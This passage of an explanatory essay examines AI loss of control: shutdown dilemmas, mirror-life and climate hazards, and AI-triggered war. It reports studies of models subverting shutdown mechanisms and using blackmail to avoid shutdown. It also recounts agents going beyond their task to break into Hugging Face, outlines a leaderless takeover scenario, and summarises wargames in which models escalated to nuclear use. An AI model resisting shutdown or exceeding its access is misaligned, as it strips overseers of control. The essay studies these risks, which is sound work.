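Monitors can also fail together without colluding. Layered safety systems depend on the layers failing under different conditions, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Some monitors also act too late to prevent harm. One that reviewed the records afterwards could only have reported the deletion at PocketOS, while one that had to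 approve each action in advance might have prevented it.

### When switching off does harm

Once people have noticed a failure, they still have to stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes this as a relatively straightforward technical task if the AI runs only in data centres. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists what responders might have to target to contain a system: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and the power supply. People also depend on most of these. Sienicki and Sienicki give human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough.

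A faulty AI system might assign hospital beds, order medicines and balance the local grid. If switching it off would kill about 1,000 people and leaving it on might kill 100,000, operators who wanted to save the most lives would switch it off once they thought the chance of the 100,000 deaths was above 1 per cent. If switching it off would kill 50,000, they would wait until they thought the chance was above 50 per cent. The more a society depends on a system, the stronger the evidence its operators will want before they stop it, and the more harm the system can do while they wait.

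Harm is harder to stop when every copy of a model has the same flaw. Operators can remove ten copies that fail at random, but a shared flaw may force them to withdraw the model on the same day from every hospital, bank and port that uses it.

A legal power to order a shutdown would not prevent the disruption that a shutdown causes. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require major developers to keep a way to shut down their models and would give the federal government emergency powers. The consultancy Gartner responded in *First Takes* by advising companies to make sure that their business processes would not collapse if an AI vendor had to go offline.

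Dependence on the AI is a serious obstacle to stopping it, but people can reduce that dependence in advance by keeping manual procedures, trained staff and a second supplier whose model does not fail in the same way. Dependence is also more likely to raise the death toll than to make the harm permanent. For people to fail to stop the AI in time, they would have to hesitate until the damage was beyond recovery, even though they had more reason to act as the harm grew.

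### Grades of lost control

The Playbook sorts loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" is minor and easy to contain. It causes losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

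Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The damage was bounded in eight of the 12, and the other four ended in extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People finally take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and a slow recovery follows.

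This count reflects what researchers have written about and doesn't measure likelihood. It also can't distinguish a huge but brief disaster from a smaller one that never ends, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. They acknowledge that a harm can rank high on one and low on the other, but they leave such cases to future research, though these cases matter most for the recovery argument.

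Their account of persistence is more useful here because it separates the difficulty of stopping the AI from that of interrupting what it has already started. They compare the second task to stopping a row of dominoes that is already falling.

Stix and colleagues also argue that solving alignment would not remove the risk, because a system with good goals can still stop working as intended, which they call "pure malfunction". In their example, from the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, users asked about one very rare string of characters and the model explained the word "distribute" instead. A pure malfunction could affect many copies of a model, because they all have the same internal settings and may react to the same rare input in the same way.

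They conclude that if capable systems have enough access to cause a loss of control, some malfunction will probably trigger one eventually. The reasoning is sound as long as the risk in each period stays above some minimum and people leave the access in place. But most of the outcomes it covers involve limited harm, and even if a serious disaster is likely at some point, a permanent one can still be very unlikely.

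### Resisting interruption to finish a task

In the cases so far, the AI has not resisted being stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a less clear case, in which an AI manages a company's supply chain. The AI might hold on to its computing resources because they help it respond faster, and resist shutdown at busy times because it cannot do its job while it is off.

Current models sometimes resist being shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes actively subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

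Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar test and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the researchers stated that allowing shutdown came first. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later DeepMind research, which found that models in earlier reports had used blackmail to avoid shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of the goal. These findings suggest that the models resisted shutdown to complete a task, not out of a general wish to survive. They are less reassuring about accidents, because real instructions are often unclear.

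A LessWrong commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, an AI resists being shut down because that would interrupt its current task. In the general form, it has learned that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

An agent of the narrow kind behaves in a power-seeking way while it resists, because it is keeping influence that it was not meant to have. It can still be a reckless agent as long as it does not aim for lasting power. Recovery depends on whether the resistance will end by itself, and that depends on the task as much as on the AI. An agent that resists until it has solved three arithmetic problems will be finished within minutes. One that is told to keep a grid stable or a supply chain running has a task with no last step, so it has a reason to resist for as long as it operates.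 It would have no interest in power for its own sake, but the people trying to switch it off would face much the same opponent as in a takeover.

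## Biological and environmental damage that cannot be undone

Damage can outlast the AI that caused it, so the recovery argument depends partly on physical questions unrelated to the AI's motives, such as how quickly a poison breaks down or whether an organism can live in soil.

### Damage that fades, stays or reproduces

Some damage fades by itself. If half of a radioactive substance decays in time *T*, the amount left after time *t* is

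*D*(*t*) = *D*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>,

where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the amount at the start. Ten half-lives remove 99.9 per cent of it, so survivors who can keep away for long enough do not have to clean anything up.

Other damage lasts until someone repairs it, and some of it, such as the extinction of a species, cannot be repaired. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, warns that deep-sea mining could irreversibly harm marine ecosystems. Whether damage counts as temporary or lasting also depends on how long people can wait. A gas that warms the planet for a thousand years eventually breaks down, but too late to help people who need a harvest next summer.

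Living things add a further problem, because they reproduce. If each organism in a population divides at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*, the population after time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>(*b* − *d*)*t*</sup>

until it runs short of food or hosts. The sign of *b* − *d* matters far more than the size of the original release. Take a slow-growing bacterium that divides at a rate of 0.10 a day. If it dies at a rate of 0.12 a day, its numbers halve about every five weeks and it disappears. If it dies at a rate of 0.05 a day, its numbers double every two weeks, which would multiply them about 80 million times in a year. Cleaning up also achieves much less. Removing half of a chemical spill halves the damage, while removing half of a growing population only sets it back by one doubling.

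Some physical changes also reinforce themselves. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. The US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) lists ice sheets, coral reefs, ocean circulation and the Amazon rainforest among the systems that may be approaching tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change continues without any further push. Unlike bacteria, however, melting ice cannot evolve resistance to people's efforts to stop it.

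### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked for ways an AI could kill everyone in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. For nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, they worked out what it would take to kill every human being and whether an AI could do it. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction. They considered only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, not whether it would try.

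The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people live too far apart for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. They also expected some people to survive the nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause.

The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer writes that people could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. Communities that cut themselves off would be the obstacle to extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

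RAND considered a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet through geoengineering, which usually means altering the climate to cool it. The team thought that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, although it could not see clearly what an AI would contribute.

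The team concluded that in all three cases an AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without humans to maintain it. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The requirements for extinction therefore include intent, which supports the recovery argument. On RAND's account, a reckless agent might kill billions of people but would not kill everyone, because someone would have to find and kill the isolated communities that remained after most of society had gone. An AI that did not aim at extinction would have no reason to do this, and its power supply would probably have failed by then.

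The support is weaker than it looks, though, because the team built each scenario around an AI that was trying to kill everyone and did not set out to find accidents. Its finding about intent is therefore good evidence about those scenarios, but not about hazards that could reach isolated survivors without help. The study also counted only extinction as an outcome, so it leaves open whether a reckless agent could cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The report warns that a reduced population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable number of people survived the first. This greater vulnerability corresponds to a larger *h* in the earlier formula for eventual recovery, *q*/(*q* + *h*).

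*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, objects that a highly capable AI need not limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands had nine million inhabitants in 1940 and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them. An AI that gained control through such a surrender could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. This second objection is a fair criticism of RAND, but it concerns takeover, so it does not apply to an AI that never seeks control. The first objection applies directly to reckless agents, because at least one proposed hazard might cause extinction without anyone having to hunt down the survivors.

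### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. With minor exceptions, life uses only one form of each. DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

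In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror organism. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), focused on mirror bacteria. Some of the researchers had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious.

The argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another largely by shape. An immune system detects bacteria with molecules that fit parts of the invader, much as a glove fits one hand, and it might respond weakly or late to a mirror version. Experiments give this some support, since mirror proteins resist being broken down for inspection by immune cells and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might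 get in the same way and keep multiplying.

Mirror bacteria would not need special adaptations to their victims. Most pathogens infect a limited range of species because they have to overcome particular defences. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could infect humans, other animals and plants, since the defences of all three rely on handed molecules.

The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most natural antibiotics might have no effect. In the growth equation, *d* would be unusually low. But much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, which would lower *b*. Some nutrients have no handedness, however, and Adamala and colleagues judge these common enough in nature for growth outside the laboratory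 to be plausible.

Scientists assessing the risk could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The bacteria would also evolve and diversify as they spread. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians is a limited precedent. It has spread across several continents in recent decades, and biologists think it has wiped out dozens of species. It can do this partly because it survives in hardier species as the vulnerable ones die out.

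If mirror bacteria behaved as Adamala and colleagues fear, people would have to survive, rebuild and correct their mistakes with the bacteria permanently present in the environment.

### What scientists dispute

No mirror bacterium exists to test, so the evidence comes from mirror molecules, ordinary bacteria and theory. Scientists disagree about how far this evidence applies to mirror bacteria.

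The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject in September 2025. National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the speakers' views, not a consensus. One speaker, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. The participants' open questions included how fast an immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether such cells could survive in natural environments, and whether natural predators could eat them. These questions concern *b* and *d*, so even the sign of *b* − *d* is unsettled. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, raised the problem of survivorship bias. Biologists' knowledge of survival in the wild comes from organisms that survived there, so it may make a new organism's chances look better than they are.

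Some experts doubt that anyone could build mirror life. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that researchers are nowhere near assembling all the parts into a working organism, and that nobody knows whether one would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions. Another expert in the article took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one had come close to making mirror life. The fact that no one is close is a reason to expect the danger later, but it does not show that the organism would be harmless once it existed.

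In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. In November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues estimated 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND. Laboratories run largely by AI might create it sooner, though faster reasoning would not remove the slow and expensive work of making and testing the parts.

International bodies have mostly accepted the warning. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly do catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and the environment. *Mirror Life* (March 2026), a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can cross them. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes an international working group that is drafting recommendations for preventing mirror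 life. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss science-diplomacy foundation, also favours red lines but wants them narrow, and thinks public accounts of the danger go beyond the science.

These warnings are less independent than they seem. WHO relies heavily on the Science paper. The National Academies held its workshop at the request of a charity whose advisory committee consists of 11 of that paper's authors. Another link is through Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote both the paper and the RAND guide. John Glass, also an author of the paper, is quoted in the title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The endorsements therefore add only a little to the original analysis. That analysis does gain some credibility because it led researchers to give up an ambition of their own.

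Adamala and colleagues warn of mass death and irreversible ecological change, but they do not predict that every human would die or that the survivors could never rebuild.

### How an AI research programme could make it by mistake

Human scientists have already come close to making this mistake. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm for mirror life in *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. They proposed it as a sealed-off system that would not affect other organisms and that industry could use without natural microbes infecting or degrading it. Church later signed the warning in *Science*. By then, the main reason to fear mirror life was the same isolation from the rest of biology that had made it look safe.

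An AI could repeat this error for ordinary commercial reasons. Some mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and WHO lists making these molecules as the main potential use of mirror bacteria. Suppose a company told an AI system to find the cheapest way to produce such drugs at scale. Mirror bacteria would look like an excellent choice because no natural virus could infect them, and a system that judged the options by cost and reliability might not consider what would happen if the bacteria escaped. The system would not be seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. If the company divided the work among many agents, each might see only a part that looked harmless.

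The danger is better known now than when Church and Regis wrote, and any capable research system could find the warnings, so ignorance is now a less likely cause. Recklessness is harder to rule out, because a research agent could know that a step was forbidden and take it anyway, much as many of the agents at Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their task.

Still, this accident would take years, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took days and needed only computers. Making a mirror organism would require major technical advances, large investments and physical laboratories. People would have to fund and supply the work all that time without understanding it, so they would have many chances to intervene. Adamala and colleagues recommend preserving these obstacles by refusing permission and funding for any project to create mirror bacteria, and by preventing the production of certain key components.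 They do not want new limits on research into mirror molecules for medicine. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they know of nobody now trying to make the bacteria.

The programme would also have to let the organism out. Designers could make it depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this protection, and accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. *Microbial Primer*, a review for microbiologists, concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

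An accidental mirror-life catastrophe therefore seems unlikely in the near future. It remains a serious counterexample to the claim that permanent damage needs an agent to maintain it, because the damage could continue even if the AI, the only agent involved, stopped pursuing the project or was switched off on the day the organisms escaped.

### The production web

The environmental case differs because the damage comes from normal business. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described it in a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In the story, companies adopt software to help their managers, and the software soon does the job better than the managers. Firms that keep humans in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the human economy.

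For a long time, people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, but they also struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are certain that the companies are not working in their interest, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The machines gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out, although no company intended this.

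Critch wanted to show that a process can be more robust than any of the agents in it. If one company became cautious, its competitors would take its customers and the web of companies would keep running. Safety researchers who checked each system separately might find nothing resembling a plan to take over.

Critch's story begins as a disaster without power-seeking. The companies compete for market share, as their owners built them to do, so outselling a rival is not power-seeking. The disaster no longer fits that description once people try to stop the companies and fail, because facilities that keep operating against human resistance are keeping control from humanity, whether or not any single system planned it. By the definitions used here, the story ends in a slow, leaderless AI takeover.

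It is therefore not a counterexample to the recovery argument. But suppose people could still switch the companies off and did so too late. The opposition would then be over, and recovery would depend on how much damage remained. Polluted water and ruined soil can take decades or centuries to recover, and some of the loss would be permanent, but people could move to land that was still usable. Losing the oxygen in the atmosphere would be fatal but extremely hard to bring about, since burning all the world's known fossil fuels would use up only a small part of it. An industry big enough to make the air unbreathable would do much visible damage first.

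The story also bears on RAND's claim that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally. RAND reasoned that the producer of the gases would have to hide production from human observers, but hiding is necessary only if the observers could otherwise stop it. A production web could emit the same gases as a by-product, without hiding them and without any intent to kill. If people could not stop it, the case would again be a takeover. If they could stop it but chose not to, the fault would lie with human politics, as it does with much of today's climate change.

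An accident seems more likely with geoengineering in its usual sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that reflecting more sunlight could cool the planet relatively quickly but have many unintended consequences. If an AI ran such a scheme and people had to shut it down after some decades, much of the warming it had masked would return within years. Farmers would have little time to adapt, and famine could follow. Switching off the scheme would therefore do great harm, but RAND's view that people could survive severe ordinary warming suggests that the shutdown would not cause extinction.

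### Obstacles to killing everyone

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, though whether they could also rebuild a civilisation is a separate question.

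Isolation protects people because communities can escape separately. If 100 remote communities each have only a 5 per cent chance of escaping a pandemic, and those chances are independent, the probability that none escapes is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. This protection is much weaker when a single cause can reach every community at once, and 100 communities might then be little safer than one. A long-lived gas, for example, mixes through the whole atmosphere. Animals could carry mirror bacteria to places that no infected person ever visited, so a community that had kept out every traveller might still find the bacteria in its soil.

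People's immune systems also vary, so a disease that kills most of its victims will usually spare some. In 1950 scientists in Australia released a virus that at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on, and the rabbit population became more resistant as the survivors bred. Neither process would necessarily protect people against mirror bacteria. Variation helps only if some people have a defence that works, and mirror bacteria might weaken defences that everyone shares. A bacterium that can live in soil also gains little from keeping its host alive, so it might not become milder. However, Adamala and colleagues expect immunity to be impaired rather than absent, and the participants at the National Academies workshop differed widely over how well people's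 immune systems would cope.

Medicine could help too. WHO expects most antibiotics to fail against mirror bacteria because the drugs are themselves handed, but a few would still work. It also thinks scientists could probably develop new drugs and some kinds of vaccine. These would be hard to make and distribute during a catastrophe, before the bacteria became resistant. Early detection would matter a great deal, since an outbreak is easiest to contain while it is small. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes using light to detect mirror organisms by their reversed handedness.

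Protecting people from mirror bacteria would not protect their crops and livestock. WHO considers it unlikely that anyone could develop and deploy countermeasures for every affected species, and Adamala and colleagues expect any countermeasures to give only limited or local protection. If the bacteria killed most crops and livestock, even a fully vaccinated population could starve. People could grow some food in sealed buildings with filtered air and sterilised water, but they would need electricity, spare parts and skilled workers to run them. The number of survivors would therefore depend on how much industry was still working.

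## War set off by an AI failure

A limited AI failure in a foreign country could provoke a war that kills far more people than the AI did, and switching off the AI would not end the war. This is a problem for the recovery argument, which relies on there being no opponent. Unlike a reckless agent, an army at war may try to make its damage last, and it adapts to whatever the other side does.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots in a crisis, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. They are concerned with AI that makes an existing crisis worse, but an AI failure could also start one.

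### From an accident to a war

An AI accident becomes a major war only if the AI does serious damage across a border, the victim blames a foreign state, the victim's leaders or automated systems respond with force, and the fighting grows. The chance of war is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, as with the four links of recovery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps has a 1-in-10 chance of happening. One failure in 10,000 would then end in a major war. If two countries were already close to fighting, each step might have an even chance, and one failure in 16 would end in war, making war 625 times as likely.

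Governments tolerate a good deal of damage from abroad without going to war. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a US government estimate. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the US responded with sanctions. Most AI failures would do less damage than NotPetya, and an operator who noticed a failure early could cut off the system's access before it caused a diplomatic problem.

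Blame is harder to control. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so if the company had denied the break-in during that week, the denial would have been honest but false. A government could likewise sincerely deny an attack that an AI in its country had carried out, and the denial would look like a lie if the victim then found proof.

A prompt admission can stop the sequence here. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed well inside Pakistan, and took two days to admit it. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate, even though both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. But an admission helps only if the victim believes it, and a government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. After an AI failure, the most convincing evidence would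 probably be the agents' own records, which outside investigators could read, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Governments might be reluctant to open such records to a rival during a crisis.

Leaders who believe they are under attack may still have time to think, since a power cut, for example, does not require a response within minutes. The dangerous exception is damage to the satellites, radars and communications that a country uses to detect and answer a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. A government that suddenly lost its warning satellites might mistake the loss for the start of a first strike. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, therefore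 assesses the risks of AI in non-nuclear weapons as well as in nuclear command.

Fighting can also stop after it starts. India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. Leaders find it easier to stop when they can talk to the other side and are confident that their own nuclear forces would survive a delay. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests adding automated "firebreaks" to command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, and moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation.

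### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

The best evidence on how people behave under the worst time pressure comes from two false computer warnings of a nuclear attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack meant for training had got into the live warning system. The air force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ruled out an attack within about six minutes.

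On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

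Both cases show that a machine's error can bring two countries closer to war even when no machine has war as a goal. People stopped the process both times, in 1979 by checking a second set of instruments and in 1983 largely through Petrov's judgement. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate his role by saying he prevented a war single-handed. His job was to report what he saw, and officers above him would have had to believe the alarm and decide to act on it.

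This offers only limited reassurance. Suppose there have been ten alarms this serious, and people caught all ten. If each alarm had a 26 per cent chance of leading to war, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of avoiding war all ten times. So even a perfect record over ten alarms cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in four. The record is also biased, because if an alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be no one left to compile it.

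An AI failure would also differ from these alarms, in which the officers could discover that nothing had happened. If an AI had disabled a satellite or blacked out a capital, every check would confirm the damage. The only mistake would be about who had caused it and why, which radar cannot determine.

Automation could remove the human check that Petrov provided. His reasoning depended on a general sense of what a real attack would look like, and no one has data from a real nuclear attack to train a system on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

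### Language models in simulated crises

Militaries are already using language models for analysis, so researchers have tested how the models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. The best-known early experiment is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight fictional nations, all run by copies of one model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn they chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

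They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole run. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four models with safety training. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The safety-trained GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

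Those models are long obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Newer models have overtaken these three too. The players moved simultaneously. Each announced an intention and then privately chose an action from a 30-step ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

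At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

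One rule in Payne's game resembles an AI failure quite closely. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider nuclear campaign, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Some models also tried to take advantage of their accidents. One reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

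The accidents were fatal because the players were already near the top of the escalation ladder, and the game's rules did much to push them there. Accidents could only make an action more extreme. The player who chose the more escalated action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a player who gained enough territory won the game. A model that escalated was therefore partly just trying to win.

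In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that an AI's objective can strongly affect whether a conflict escalates. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. Others attribute escalation to training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the results too.

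The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Eight models answered 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. The questions covered crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. On the crisis questions, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

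The language used can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that could not strike back. Each combination of model, language and scenario was run 30 times. When the side it advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language.

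GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's simulation, including one against a copy of itself, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These figures measure different things, since a game gives many chances to use a weapon and a question gives only one. Even so, how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike depends mostly on what the test designers ask it to do, so no single number can describe it.

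Few studies compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four multi-round crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but later diverged, and the models mostly justified them in terms of stability and cooperation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested a much simpler game, in which each agent could only attack or do nothing. War often broke out early, but letting the agents send public messages reduced the number of mutual first strikes, which is weak evidence in favor of hotlines between real governments.

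A simulated crisis can show that a model sometimes gives terrible advice, or that its advice changes with the wording, and both are good reasons to keep it away from real decisions. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that this kind of stress test is the proper use of open-ended wargames today, and that no wargame run with language models should guide policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One danger Matlin lists is that a model may both choose the moves and decide what happens next. Rivera and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the consequences of every turn.

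The experiments cannot give the probability of a real war, because a president who orders a nuclear strike may die in the retaliation, along with everyone the president knows, and a model in a game has no such reason to hesitate. They also do not test whether an AI accident would cause a crisis, because most of them begin with the dispute already under way. They are relevant only to the last two steps of the sequence, and only if leaders rely on models like these for advice.

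### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. In May 2026, the United States repeated its commitment to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing and for carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. India made its statement in February 2026.

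Governments describe human control differently. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but under the leaders' wording an AI could still recommend a launch as long as a person gave the order. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

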